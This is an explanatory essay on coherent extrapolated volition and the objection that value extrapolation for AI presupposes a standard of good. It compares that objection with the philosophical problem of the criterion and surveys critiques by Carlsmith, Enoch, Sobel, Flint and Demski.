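# Finding a value target for AI without first settling what counts as good

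## What value extrapolation is and why it looks circular

Value extrapolation is a family of proposals for choosing the value target of a very powerful AI system, meaning whatever its makers build or train it to bring about or respect. The makers have the system work out what people would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection, and the result becomes the value target. The more obvious approach is to write the target down directly, for example as a list of rules or a description of a good society. In the best-known version of value extrapolation, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the system would extrapolate the wishes of all humankind and act where they agree. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

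Value extrapolation is appealing because nobody has to settle what is good before building the machine. Critics reply that somebody does, since calling something "improved" already makes a judgment about what is good. Their objection resembles the problem of the criterion, an old puzzle in the theory of knowledge in which we seem to need a criterion to identify correct judgments, but also seem to need correct judgments to choose the criterion. Philosophers have given four main answers to the puzzle. AI builders also have to ask which of these answers a machine could carry out, since it might be able to carry out only some of them.

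### The case against writing values in directly

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a wiki to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the example of ancient Greeks building the first superintelligent machine. If they had given it their own ideals, it would have kept arranging glorious deaths in battle for as long as it ran, whatever later generations came to think. The Greeks might have noticed that people change their minds, and suspected that they were wrong about something, but they could not have told which of their convictions was mistaken. People today are in the same position.

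Yudkowsky makes the point over a shorter period, noting that plenty of Americans alive in 2004 could remember when black passengers had to sit at the back of the bus. He then names present practices that might horrify people later, such as sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages. He claims only that slavery once looked normal too, not that either practice is a crime.

A written list of values can get some values wrong and leave others out. Suppose human values are a sum of components, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + …, with one component for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. (Yudkowsky grants that human minds do not run on utility functions, so this model understates the list-writers' difficulty.) Programmers who write ten commandments transfer at best ten rough copies, V₁ to V₁₀. Some copies will differ from their originals, and U₁₁ onwards will be missing entirely.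 A powerful optimiser would pursue the ten and override the rest, for instance by taking away people's liberty to keep them from harm. Even a long list can leave values out. The philosopher William Frankena listed dozens of things worth having for their own sake, starting with life, consciousness and health, and Arbital cites his list as an example of one that is still incomplete.

An AI's makers need a way to tell good changes in values from bad ones without specifying the final values in advance. Letting the AI's values change with the times isn't enough because, as Arbital puts it, "every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement". For example, the AI could predict what civilisation will believe in a thousand years and act on that, but its own actions would shape those beliefs. Even if it didn't interfere, people might by then have wrecked their own minds while trying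 to modify their brains. The candidates for good changes are those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hardly helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B, as distinct from Fred's decision to ask for box A.

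He describes what went wrong in several ways: Fred was disappointed; Fred would predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently; Fred wanted the box with the diamond, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was; and Fred would have chosen box B if he had known the diamond was in it. In this example the descriptions agree, and the step from decision to volition is easy to miss. But the descriptions can disagree. A pill that made Fred content with any box would remove his disappointment and regret without getting him the diamond.

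The step gets longer as the question gets harder. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, he would need years of schooling before he could say what he wanted the code of a powerful AI to look like, and he would have to answer moral questions that he did not yet know how to ask. Different possible versions of Fred would finish the schooling and write different programs. Some of his present wishes would still be relevant, since he would certainly not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. Getting from this Fred to a verdict requires a procedure that takes in facts about his mind and the world and returns an estimate of what he would want. Yudkowsky calls such a procedure a "dynamic" and warns that the label guarantees nothing, because it could also be applied to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

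The definition of CEV is one long, admittedly poetic sentence, which Yudkowsky then explains phrase by phrase. It begins with changes to the people whose wishes the machine extrapolates. The machine works out what they would wish if they "knew more", as when Fred learns where the diamond is, and if they "thought faster". Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might see and prefer a much simpler method after another week's thought. Yudkowsky also extends "thought faster" to cover thinking smarter, which he calls an arbitrary declaration.

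The third change is that people "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve, and the rest is rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to be free of it. An extrapolated Fred whose hatred has faded is appalled at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is Fred's decision but no part of his volition. The fourth change is that people "had grown up farther together". People form their views in company, so a model of someone deciding everything alone would be poor, and it would also leave out the social forces that make people nicer.

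The next two phrases are needed because the machine must extrapolate the wishes of billions of people, not just Fred's. The machine acts "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and where humanity's course depends on decisions that people have yet to make, it leaves the options open. It also acts "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", which differs from counting votes because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. In Arbital's stock example, nearly everyone would still want, on reflection, not to be eaten by a paperclip-making machine, but people would continue to disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should act on the shared wish and stay out of the disagreement.

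The end of the sentence applies to the procedure itself. Because the machine extrapolates "as we wish that extrapolated", it leaves out any desire that Fred would want left out. Because it interprets the result "as we wish that interpreted", the procedure may rewrite itself or be replaced entirely.

A program that did all this would need to detect when its conclusions might be unreliable. Yudkowsky names three quantities for this purpose, but he calls them ad hoc and expects better theory to replace them.

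- *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on things nobody can compute, his volition on bananas is spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain indignantly if he did not.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At short distance he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At long distance the result would be blankly incomprehensible to him.

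These quantities make the procedure cautious, and more cautious about acting than about refraining. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's very distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons no living person could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is not a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle together grow too large, the young AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down, rather than guessing. It may also return the answer that humanity does not want anything coherent in that case.

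Yudkowsky drafted rules for how much agreement the machine needs before it acts, but by the end of the same section he regarded them as rules for a pleasant world to live in, which might not belong in the starting program. CEV is meant to be an initial dynamic, meaning the first extrapolation procedure, which the programmers choose and which may later replace itself. Its main job is to find out what procedure people would prefer to it, so it need not be right, only good enough to get a sensible answer to that question. However, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," Yudkowsky writes, and the initial dynamic must be well-defined in an engineer's sense before it can find out anything. He considers an outside check, a single "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and answers yes or no, but even that person only accepts or rejects what the chosen procedure produced.

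Arbital treats CEV as far too difficult to attempt with the first powerful AI. It recommends CEV as a second step, which rival groups could agree on in advance and take once they have a more limited system under control.

### The circularity objection

Somebody, then, has to choose the initial dynamic. The objection is that the choice presupposes what CEV promised to deliver. Set out in steps, it runs:

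1. Extrapolation changes people's views, and it must count some changes as improvements and reject others.
2. To count a change as an improvement, one needs a standard of what is good.
3. The standard of what is good is the thing that extrapolation had to supply.
4. So extrapolation cannot begin until somebody has already done its work.

A critic in *coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an Alignment Forum essay, similarly asks for a viable starting point for the process, a reasonable dynamic, and a basis for deciding what counts as viable or reasonable.

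Nobody seriously disputes the first step, and the potted plant example is enough to establish it. Turning Fred into a plant changes the result of extrapolating his values, and no one thinks the plant's wishes are Fred's.

The second step is the one that defenders of CEV can dispute. Correcting Fred's belief about the boxes requires knowing where the diamond is, which is not a question about what is good. Yudkowsky hopes to treat the whole procedure this way, by posing the question so that approximating its answer is a matter of "simple fact". If that worked for the whole procedure, the machine would need only a standard of truth about the world at the outset, and this particular circle would not arise.

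This works well for "knew more" in the case of the boxes, but less well for the hunter-gatherer, who has years of schooling ahead of him. Somebody has to choose what he learns, and Yudkowsky expects that different versions of Fred would reach different conclusions. In Arbital's version, "thought faster" involves more than processor speed, because people also weigh more arguments and assess whether they are valid. For moral arguments, the standard of validity is part of what is in dispute. "Grown up farther together" depends on values more openly. Yudkowsky wants to include the social forces that contribute to "niceness", and he allows that some cultural trends may not be worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The Arbital article concedes that even "know more" seems "complicated and value-laden".

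The remaining phrase, "more the people we wished we were", is the cleverest. It is meant to get a standard of good without the programmers supplying one, since Fred already has one. Yudkowsky makes this point against anyone who would rather extrapolate only humanity's compassion and leave out its hatred. The judgment that compassion is better came from a human brain, so a procedure that extrapolates human brains will pick it up without anyone writing it in.

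This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether the machine consults Fred's present idea of a better person or an improved one. If it consults the present idea, the problem of the Greek warrior returns. He may well wish he were braver in battle, and extrapolating him in that direction brings back the glorious deaths. If it consults an improved idea, some process must already have improved it. Steve's case has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Yudkowsky lets Fred's hatred fade and keeps his belief that hatred does not justify killing, but another procedure could weaken the belief and keep the hatred. There are sensible grounds for preferring the first, since Fred endorses the belief and would like to be rid of the hatred, and Yudkowsky supposes that this wish would deepen with the years. Still, siding with what the person endorses is a rule that somebody chose. In Arbital's words, greater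 self-control raises the question of which parts of the self "normatively get to control which other parts".

Whether the third step is true depends on the role given to extrapolation. Some people hold a stronger thesis than CEV, which LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* presents as a theory of morality. They think that asking what is right is the same as asking what one's own extrapolated self would decide. No standard of good then exists apart from the extrapolation, so the third step is true by definition. CEV is only a proposal about what to build, so an engineer can reject the moral theory, admit to starting with a rough idea of good, and use extrapolation to refine it. This makes the reasoning less circular, but the rough idea then influences the outcome and needs its own defence. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is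 still a decision."

### The problem of the criterion

This difficulty is much older than the idea of extrapolating someone's values. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written around the end of the second century, Sextus Empiricus records the arguments the Greek sceptics used to reach suspension of judgment. One of them is about circular reasoning, where the proof meant to establish a claim itself needs support from that claim. Since they could not assume either one to establish the other, the sceptics suspended judgment about both.

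Sextus was arguing against the later Stoics. Tigani explains in *Criterion of truth and common beliefs* that they considered an account of the criterion of truth the first and indispensable part of logic, and that Sextus gave a whole book to attacking it. He also distinguished two senses of "criterion". One is a standard for deciding what is real, and the other is a standard of action, by which a person does some things and refrains from others. The sceptics attacked the claim to possess the first and went on living by the second, which for them meant following appearances. A value target is also a standard of action, so it matters whether an agent can have one without a standard for deciding what is real.

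According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, interest in the problem faded after Sextus and revived with Montaigne in the late sixteenth century. Hegel took it up in 1807, as did Cardinal Mercier and his student Coffey around 1900. Philosophers discuss it today mainly because of the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who came to it through Coffey and Mercier.

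*The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) starts from Montaigne's version of the problem. To know whether things are as they seem, we need a procedure for telling true appearances from false ones. But to know whether the procedure works, we must already know which appearances are true.

He illustrates the circle with an example from Descartes. Someone has a pile of apples and wants to throw out the bad ones before they spoil the rest. This is easy because people know what a bad apple looks and feels like, but when sorting beliefs, the method is itself in question. Someone might say that science and common sense sort beliefs well, and point to the good beliefs they leave in the pile. The sceptic will then ask how anyone can tell that those beliefs are good, and why a person who can tell needs a method at all.

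Chisholm reduces the problem of the criterion to two questions. Question A is "What do we know?" and question B is "How are we to decide whether we know?" Answering either one seems to require answering the other first. DePaul (1988), in *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics*, applies the same pattern to morality, where A becomes "Which of our actions are morally right?" and B becomes "What are the criteria of right action?" Value extrapolation raises a pair of questions of the same kind.

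| | Chisholm on knowledge | DePaul on morality | Value extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A: the cases | What do we know? | Which of our actions are morally right? | Which extrapolated wishes should an AI act on? |
| Question B: the criterion | How are we to decide whether we know? | What are the criteria of right action? | Which changes to a person count as improvements? |
| Why B seems to need A | One tests a method by whether it yields knowledge | One tests a principle by its verdicts on actions | One tests a change by whether it leads to better wishes |

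CEV is a procedure, but having a procedure doesn't by itself answer question B, which asks for a criterion. DePaul distinguishes the two in a footnote. A criterion of right action names a property by which one can pick out the right actions, while a procedure is any way of finding them. If B asked only for a procedure, A and B would no longer differ, because even a person who starts from particular cases follows a procedure. In extrapolation, the criterion is the rule within the procedure that separates improvements from other changes. Two programmers could both run something called CEV and disagree completely about that rule.

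Chisholm allowed three answers to his questions, and later philosophers added more. Andrew Cling counted eight that are not sceptical. Four positions are enough to show the range of answers.

Sceptics answer this problem by saying that neither the judgments nor the criterion can come first, so we can have neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two assumptions behind this view. The first is that neither question has an answer independent of the other, and the second is that questions which depend on each other in this way have no answer. A sceptic about extrapolation would say that no one can justify preferring CEV's changes to the potted plant's, however strongly everyone feels the difference.

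Chisholm coined the term "methodism" for taking a criterion or procedure as given and using it to decide particular cases. His example is John Locke, who began from the rule that knowledge must derive from sense experience and judged particular beliefs by it. A methodist about extrapolation first fixes the improvements, such as more knowledge and more time to think, and then accepts whatever wishes result.

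The particularist works in the opposite direction, taking some particular judgments as given and deriving the criterion from them. Chisholm admired Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore for this approach. Moore held that he knew this was a hand, and that implying otherwise counted against a theory. (In ethics, "particularism" also names a different view, that there are no moral principles.) A particularist about extrapolation starts from verdicts such as "Fred's volition does not include killing Steve" and looks for a procedure that produces them.

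Under coherentism, one starts with both judgments and criteria, gives neither priority, and revises each against the other until they support one another. Cling describes this as "balancing beliefs against criteria and criteria against beliefs". Reflective equilibrium is the usual name for both the balanced state and the method of reaching it. If extrapolation produced a horrifying output, a coherentist could count that against the procedure, but could also take strong support for the procedure as a reason to doubt the horrified reaction.

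Chisholm sided with the particularists, but he admitted that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." He thought this was as true of the sceptic as of everyone else, since the sceptic's two assumptions are no better proven than Locke's rule or Moore's hand. If he is right, the circularity objection to CEV is somewhat weaker, because every attempt to justify a starting point is circular in the same way, and the objection applies equally to a rival value target such as a written constitution. But the people who choose an initial dynamic still have to say what they have taken for granted, and why they assumed that rather than something else.

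### What a machine could carry out

A philosopher can recommend "careful reflection" and leave the reader to fill in the rest. A programmer cannot, so any answer to the problem that is to guide an AI must also be runnable. Four things are required of a runnable procedure:

1. Its inputs are obtainable.
2. Its steps are computable and affordable.
3. It has a stopping rule.
4. None of its instructions contains an undefined value word.

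CEV has difficulty meeting the first two. As input, Yudkowsky suggests either "a complete readout of your brain-state" or an approximate model of the mind. Nobody can obtain the readout. The model is more realistic, and he speculates that even very crude models of people might predict a few points on which nearly everyone would agree. The machine's steps approximate an ideal process in which everyone alive gains new knowledge, thinks for a year, and grows up for fifty, all while influencing one another, to see what they would then believe. He calls social interaction probably intractable for real-world prediction, so the procedure estimates spread and does not promise a single answer. Precision also has a moral limit, because a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person.

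Yudkowsky sketches a stopping rule. The machine extrapolates far enough that people's medium-distance wishes cohere and do not clash with vetoes from more distant extrapolations. If that fails, it tries one other order of evaluation. If that fails too, it stops, because humankind does not seem to want anything. The rule is crude, but a machine could follow it if it had measures of coherence and distance.

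Only the fourth requirement bears on circularity, and the instruction "make the person wiser" shows how a procedure can fail it. A machine with a perfect model of Fred, unlimited computing power and an order to stop after one round still could not begin, because nothing in the instruction determines which of the countless possible changes to Fred would make him wiser. Arbital raises the same objection to telling a machine to do what is right, since the programmers must put in "an actual computable question" rather than just a word.

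A present-day language model would follow the instruction and describe a wiser Fred, drawing on how people used the word "wiser" in its training data. But the model's learned sense of the word would then serve as its definition, so training would have supplied a standard of good that nobody had examined or chosen.

A reader suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare individual's vision might be what most people would come to want once they were "wise enough". Yudkowsky asked in return how the procedure could know what is wiser, except by looking at people's own judgments of wisdom. He replaced the word with a nonsense one to show the circularity. Asking what definition of "flongy" a man named Fred would choose if he were flongier is circular, because the question needs the definition it is meant to produce. But we can ask what definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster.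 We can then ask a Fred who is wiser by that definition for a second one, and so on, perhaps until the answers stop changing, while the machine tracks how far he has moved from the original Fred. This version never uses "wiser" before defining it, but it depends on whether anyone can spell out "knew more" and "thought faster", the terms used in the first round, without using a value word.

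## The sceptical view that the circle cannot be broken

Sceptics about extrapolation doubt that anyone can specify "knew more" and "thought faster" without first deciding what is good. Critics who call extrapolation circular may be making any of three complaints, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

A definition is circular if "good" means "what an improved person would want" and "improved" means "changed for the good". A justification is circular if the programmers trust their account of improvement only because they like the wishes it produces, and like those wishes only because an improved person would have them. The engineer's complaint is that nobody can write the program because it contains an unspecified term, which is not a problem of circularity.

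These faults can occur separately. Yudkowsky's procedure for turning Fred into a potted plant is defined without circularity, and a programmer with the right technology could write it, but there is no reason to trust its result. Nearly everyone would approve of the instruction "make Fred wiser", but nobody could program it as it stands.

### Defining the good by what an improved person would want

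Philosophers were defining value by extrapolation long before CEV, and an article that crazy88 co-wrote for LessWrong retraces their reasoning. If whatever a person desires is good for her, then drinking bleach is good for someone who mistakes it for water. So perhaps what is good for her is what she would desire if she were fully informed. But someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, and a fully informed version of her would have no desire to, since she would already know them. Ideal-advisor theories avoid this problem by counting something as good for a person if a fully informed and perfectly rational version of her would advise her to pursue it.

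A theory that defines good as what a perfectly rational person would want is circular if being perfectly rational includes caring about the right things. The most influential versions avoid this by improving mainly the person's information. But Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what reason these theorists have to improve the person at all.

Enoch uses the example of a watch, which Sobel (2009) quotes in replying to him in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. People who want to know the time make sure the battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no point in charging the battery. The theories that Enoch criticises hold that a person's desires make things good for her. If so, it is hard to see why the desires should be corrected, unless there is already a right answer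 for them to reach. Enoch suspects that these philosophers began with actual desires, noticed some embarrassing results, and changed the theory to avoid them. He exempts only those who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value.

Sobel thinks a better reason is that a desire resting on a false picture of its object is not really a desire for that object as it is. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, careful testers would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They can do this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer, because they are only trying to show her accurately what each one is like to eat. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

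The ice cream answer is good and also covers Fred and his diamond, but it justifies only the part of CEV that gives people accurate information. It doesn't justify letting Fred's hatred of Steve fade or including the social forces that make people nicer. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes several people whose values seem to need correcting. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and telling him so would be enough to correct him. Harriet has a sadistic desire to see a colleague fail, and wishes she didn't have it. Giovanni holds three moral convictions that can't all be true. Harriet and Giovanni can't learn what to give up from facts about the world.

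The sceptic's best case comes from Carlsmith's search for a rule for extrapolating a person's values without first settling what counts as good. He first looks for a rule that doesn't depend on the person's own attitudes, and the most promising candidate is to give the person all the facts and see what he wants. No human brain could hold them, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants a world full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. The being says it is a bit like happiness, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious or lost its way, and it isn't clear what further fact could settle which. Learning can also change people's values without correcting any error. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its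 readers into egoists. An extrapolation of an altruist's values should include reading it only if the change is insight rather than brainwashing.

A person's present attitudes may not settle which way of reflecting to use. He may already trust some ways more than others, but people have conflicting views about this too, and some would choose badly. Someone might endorse a procedure that fixes his beliefs early and leaves him permanently deceived. Appealing to what he would choose if he were better informed means relying on his improved attitudes, and somebody then has to say which improvement is meant. Requiring a procedure that the improved person would approve of doesn't help much, because anyone who can brainwash a man into maximising paperclips can probably also make him think of the brainwashing as enlightenment. "Self-ratification is too cheap," Carlsmith writes. Adding checks leads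 to a regress, because if ten copies of a person think for a thousand years while ten more check every step, he can always ask why there weren't a hundred copies.

Carlsmith directs these arguments at a theory of what value is, and CEV doesn't have to be one. As crazy88's article points out, a definition of value must give a plausible answer in every case, while CEV only has to help an AI find out what is valuable with reasonable accuracy. This distinction answers the complaint about circular definition. It also makes Enoch's watch an argument for extrapolation, since we have good reason to improve a measuring instrument. But people who repair a watch check it against another clock. If the builders of CEV have nothing to check it against, they still face the problem of the criterion, even though they have avoided a circular definition.

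### Extrapolating a single person

Sobel published four objections to ideal-advisor theories years before he defended idealisation against Enoch. An article by crazy88 applies them to "Personal CEV", the extrapolation of one person's volition, which may be a necessary step in extrapolating humankind's.

The "too many voices" objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different ideal advisor for each moment of her life, and these advisors may disagree. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading off their advice.

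Two more objections concern experience. Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. In his example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a particular one would have been like as the first. The most plausible remedy he could find was amnesia, where the advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next one fresh, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life alongside many others may be so unlike living it that the advisor still misjudges it. The process might also drive the advisor mad. The theorist can insist on a sane advisor, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her would go mad too.

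Sobel's last objection is that the advisor might decide the ordinary person would be better off dead. The advisor has known a far better existence, and so might see the ordinary person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and judge it by how far it falls short instead of by how good it is.

crazy88 and the co-author reply with a parliamentary model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament where they vote and trade. This gives the machine a way to combine the voices, and since each member lives only one life, nobody needs amnesia. The better-off-dead objection keeps most of its force, as the article admits. No member has lived every life, so they may misjudge how theirs compare with the rest, though their combined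 knowledge might still be good enough for practical purposes.

The article also notes that if most of the possible paths lead to madness, a parliament chosen at random would be mad as well. Someone would have to screen the candidates, and would need a standard of sound judgment to do so. The parliament therefore answers most of Sobel's objections but not the sceptic's, because the sceptic can still ask what standard was used to choose the seats and the voting rules.

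### A program with a term left open

A defender of CEV, commenting on crazy88's article, explains the engineer's complaint with a story about chess. A philosophy student advises a programmer to have the machine make "good moves", meaning moves that are wise, well informed, and unlikely to look bad later, but the programmer can't use any of this. A usable definition would be that a good move leads, whatever the opponent does, to a position that a computable test identifies as won. With this definition, the programmer knows what to approximate, even though no computer could follow every line of play to the end.

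The defender thinks extrapolation can be made equally definite. An AI that predicts a person accurately will predict that she drinks the bleach. But if it can separate her basic values from her beliefs about the world, it can replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and rerun the model of her decision, in which she now asks for water. The defender concedes that the model of a real person would be very messy and that getting coherent advice from it isn't trivial.

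The AI researcher Alex Flint doubts that this kind of definition captures what people hope for from CEV, and offers four thought experiments to show why. In the first, a robot vacuum cleaner has a goal, a map and a planner, clearly separated in its code, so it should be the ideal subject for extrapolation. If it were given a floor plan of the whole Earth and a better planner, it would try to vacuum the whole Earth, and nothing would lead it to reconsider whether clean floors matter so much. We would hope for something different from a person who has spent her life conforming to local conventions. We would want her to question those conventions as she grew wiser, and would be disappointed if she only became better at conforming. Replacing beliefs with better ones, as happened to the vacuum cleaner, works in the bleach example because nobody wants the thirsty woman to reconsider her thirst,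 but it leaves out the changes in values that CEV was also supposed to allow.

The next thought experiment concerns which of a person's psychological states an AI should act on once it has extrapolated her. Suppose the AI predicts what the extrapolated person would dream about and acts on those dreams. This seems a terrible idea, but desires are also psychological states, and Flint asks what principle makes them a better guide. One possible answer is that desires are at least about how things should go. But so are many other states, and a programmer would have to choose among them. Carlsmith lists judgments, commitments, cares, intentions and plans, among others, and notes that different theories rely on different ones.

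Flint then asks how much detail about a person a model must contain. A very simple language model could be a table, built from someone's tweets, of how often each word follows each other word. No method of extrapolation could make that table wise. A method that could should also work on a one-pixel picture of the person's face, and anyone who had it would not need CEV. There must be some minimum level of detail, but nobody knows what it is. A far richer language model trained on everything the person wrote might or might not meet it. Some versions of CEV require builders to act on the result without inspecting it first, and those builders could mistake nonsense for wisdom too advanced to understand.

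The last case is about the simulated world in which the extrapolated person grows up. In it, machine learning was invented in a society where everyone believed in astrology. Researchers there build a simulation, find that the planets have no influence on people's lives in it, and adjust the model until the planets do. After living in the simulation for ages, the person believes in astrology and has excellent evidence for it. This is the most troubling of the four cases for a defender of CEV, because it concerns "knew more", which looked like the safest part. Flint suggests that our own models may contain a similar mistake, in some assumption so basic that we don't notice making it.

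### Whether extra layers of indirection help

To fill in the missing details, Arbital suggests first building an AI that works out what its programmers mean by their instructions, and then telling it to carry out CEV. Flint replies that such an AI would search the programmers' minds for what they meant by extrapolating someone towards wisdom, and would find nothing definite. He sees this as part of a pattern, which he calls a "conservation of wisdom principle". Each new layer of indirection is supposed to let future wisdom solve a present problem, but designing the layer requires a decision now that is just as deep as the one it replaces.

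Abram Demski, another AI researcher, agrees that people keep adding layers, and says his own research in effect proposes infinitely many. But he thinks each well-made layer achieves something. Writing down what is good seems hopeless to him, partly because people are likely to get it wrong. Having a machine learn values from people seems less hopeless. Giving it feedback on whether it is learning them well seems better still, because the programmers then don't have to specify the learning rule exactly. He also prefers indirect methods for a political reason. He thinks writing one's own idea of goodness into a powerful AI is too much like installing a dictator, which is illegitimate even if the dictator is good, because other people had no proper say.

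Demski doesn't claim that the layers approach perfection, and says the project still fails if people don't put enough good information into each one. So he and Flint agree that a choice always remains, but differ about how hard it is. Flint's examples show that nobody has yet removed the choice, but not that it is equally hard at every level. Judging whether a student is learning well is often easier than writing the textbook. But in the astrology case, feedback from the researchers would have made things worse, because they all shared the same error.

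A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay suggests a more modest kind of progress, in which people improve themselves in "little baby steps", approving each step in turn. The early steps would deal with obvious problems, such as the risk of extinction. The commenter expects the method to lose its value quickly once only the difficult questions about the best kind of improvement are left, and doubts that even the early steps are free of value judgments.

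### Whether the sceptic is any better placed

Chisholm called every solution to the problem of the criterion "unappealing", including scepticism, which he thought begs the question like the rest. Sceptics may protest that they assume nothing, and that scepticism is what remains when the other positions have failed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Chisholm by pointing out that a particularist could defend particularism in the same way, by citing the problems with the other positions.

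This reply is fair to anyone who claims that extrapolation can never start. Flint and Carlsmith found gaps in particular proposals, which doesn't prove that every proposal must fail. The reply is less fair to the ancient sceptics, who suspended judgment instead. Someone who says only that he has seen no good reason to prefer CEV's changes to a rival's hasn't begged any question, but he also hasn't shown that the project is impossible.

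The philosopher Robert Amico argued that we can stop looking for an answer to the problem of the criterion once we see that no answer could be justified to a sceptic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a question is a problem for someone only as long as she has rational doubt about the answer. She can lose that doubt by finding an answer or by discovering that none is possible, just as people stop worrying about how to square the circle once they see that nobody can do it.

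Sharon Ryan objected that Amico had simply agreed with the sceptic. He replied that the sceptic can't justify his position to the particularist or the methodist either, so none of them wins. This doesn't fully answer her objection, because the sceptic may only have meant that there is no acceptable answer. Andrew Cling made a different criticism that applies more directly to AI. He argued that the problem doesn't depend on having a sceptic to convince, because it comes from a conflict among things we ourselves find plausible. A team building CEV could believe that it needs a standard of improvement before it starts, that only extrapolation can supply the standard, and that it can start now. Those beliefs conflict with or without a sceptic. A philosopher who accepts Amico's argument can stop working on the problem, but the team still has to decide what code to write.

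### What a sceptic should recommend

Suspending judgment about what is good doesn't settle what to build. A powerful AI will have some value target, even if only the one its training happened to produce, and a team that refuses to build such an AI leaves the choice of target to others. A written list of values doesn't solve the problem, because the sceptic's objection applies to it too.

A builder could treat an extrapolation procedure as the ancient sceptics treated appearances, using it because it seems sensible without claiming that it is correct. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that using a method one won't claim to know is just a strange form of scepticism. He considers this position unstable, because it is unclear how an argument can support its conclusion if nobody can vouch for a crucial premise. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants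 to show that the AI's conclusions are right. It matters less to someone who has to choose among the available options, as long as she doesn't later treat the output as established.

In practice, the sceptic should not treat any extrapolation as final. Carlsmith similarly treats his own imagined selves as "candidate advisors" whom he may listen to or ignore. A consistent sceptic should favour AI systems that do limited tasks people can judge by ordinary standards, take actions people can undo, and can be reliably stopped and given a different target. These preferences are value judgments too, but the sceptic can act on them as appearances. He can also reject some options without knowing which is best. As Carlsmith observes, people who can't agree on a voting procedure may still agree to reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

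A machine could carry out part of this policy itself. Suspending judgment is easy to program, and CEV already includes a rule for stopping when people's wishes don't cohere. But a machine that suspended judgment on every question of value would never do anything, and one that followed appearances would need somebody to supply them, perhaps from present customs or from the text it was trained on. The sceptic's advice also depends on people remaining able to correct the machine. If they were about to build one they could never correct, the sceptic could advise them against it but couldn't tell them which target to give it.

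## The methodist view, which fixes the procedure first

Methodists think a team about to build a machine that nobody can later correct should settle on a procedure for working out what people would want, write it down exactly, and accept the result. This is good advice only if people who disagree about what is good can still agree on a procedure, and somebody can write it in terms a machine could follow.

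### Agreeing on a method while disputing the answer

In an example from Arbital, two honest physicists, Millikan and Nannikan, disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is a million times smaller. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and both would be sure that a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams was wrong. But they both trust experiment, so they could agree to give the AI some version of probability theory and a preference for simple hypotheses, and let it work out the mass. Each would expect the AI to arrive at their own figure.

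The moral case is meant to work in the same way. Alice and Bob suspect that their extrapolated wishes would differ, and Alice wants the AI to follow hers. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she would have to convince them that her extrapolated wishes are more likely than Bob's to match their own. But if they care about that match, they may as well ask for everyone's extrapolated wishes to count. Arbital therefore calls extrapolating everyone a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. They can also agree on it early and set up checks to hold whoever builds the AI to the agreement.

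Arbital admits that all this is easier before the AI has produced an answer. The physicists have the further advantage of a long record of experimental results that people could check in other ways, whereas nobody has a record of past extrapolations that turned out well.

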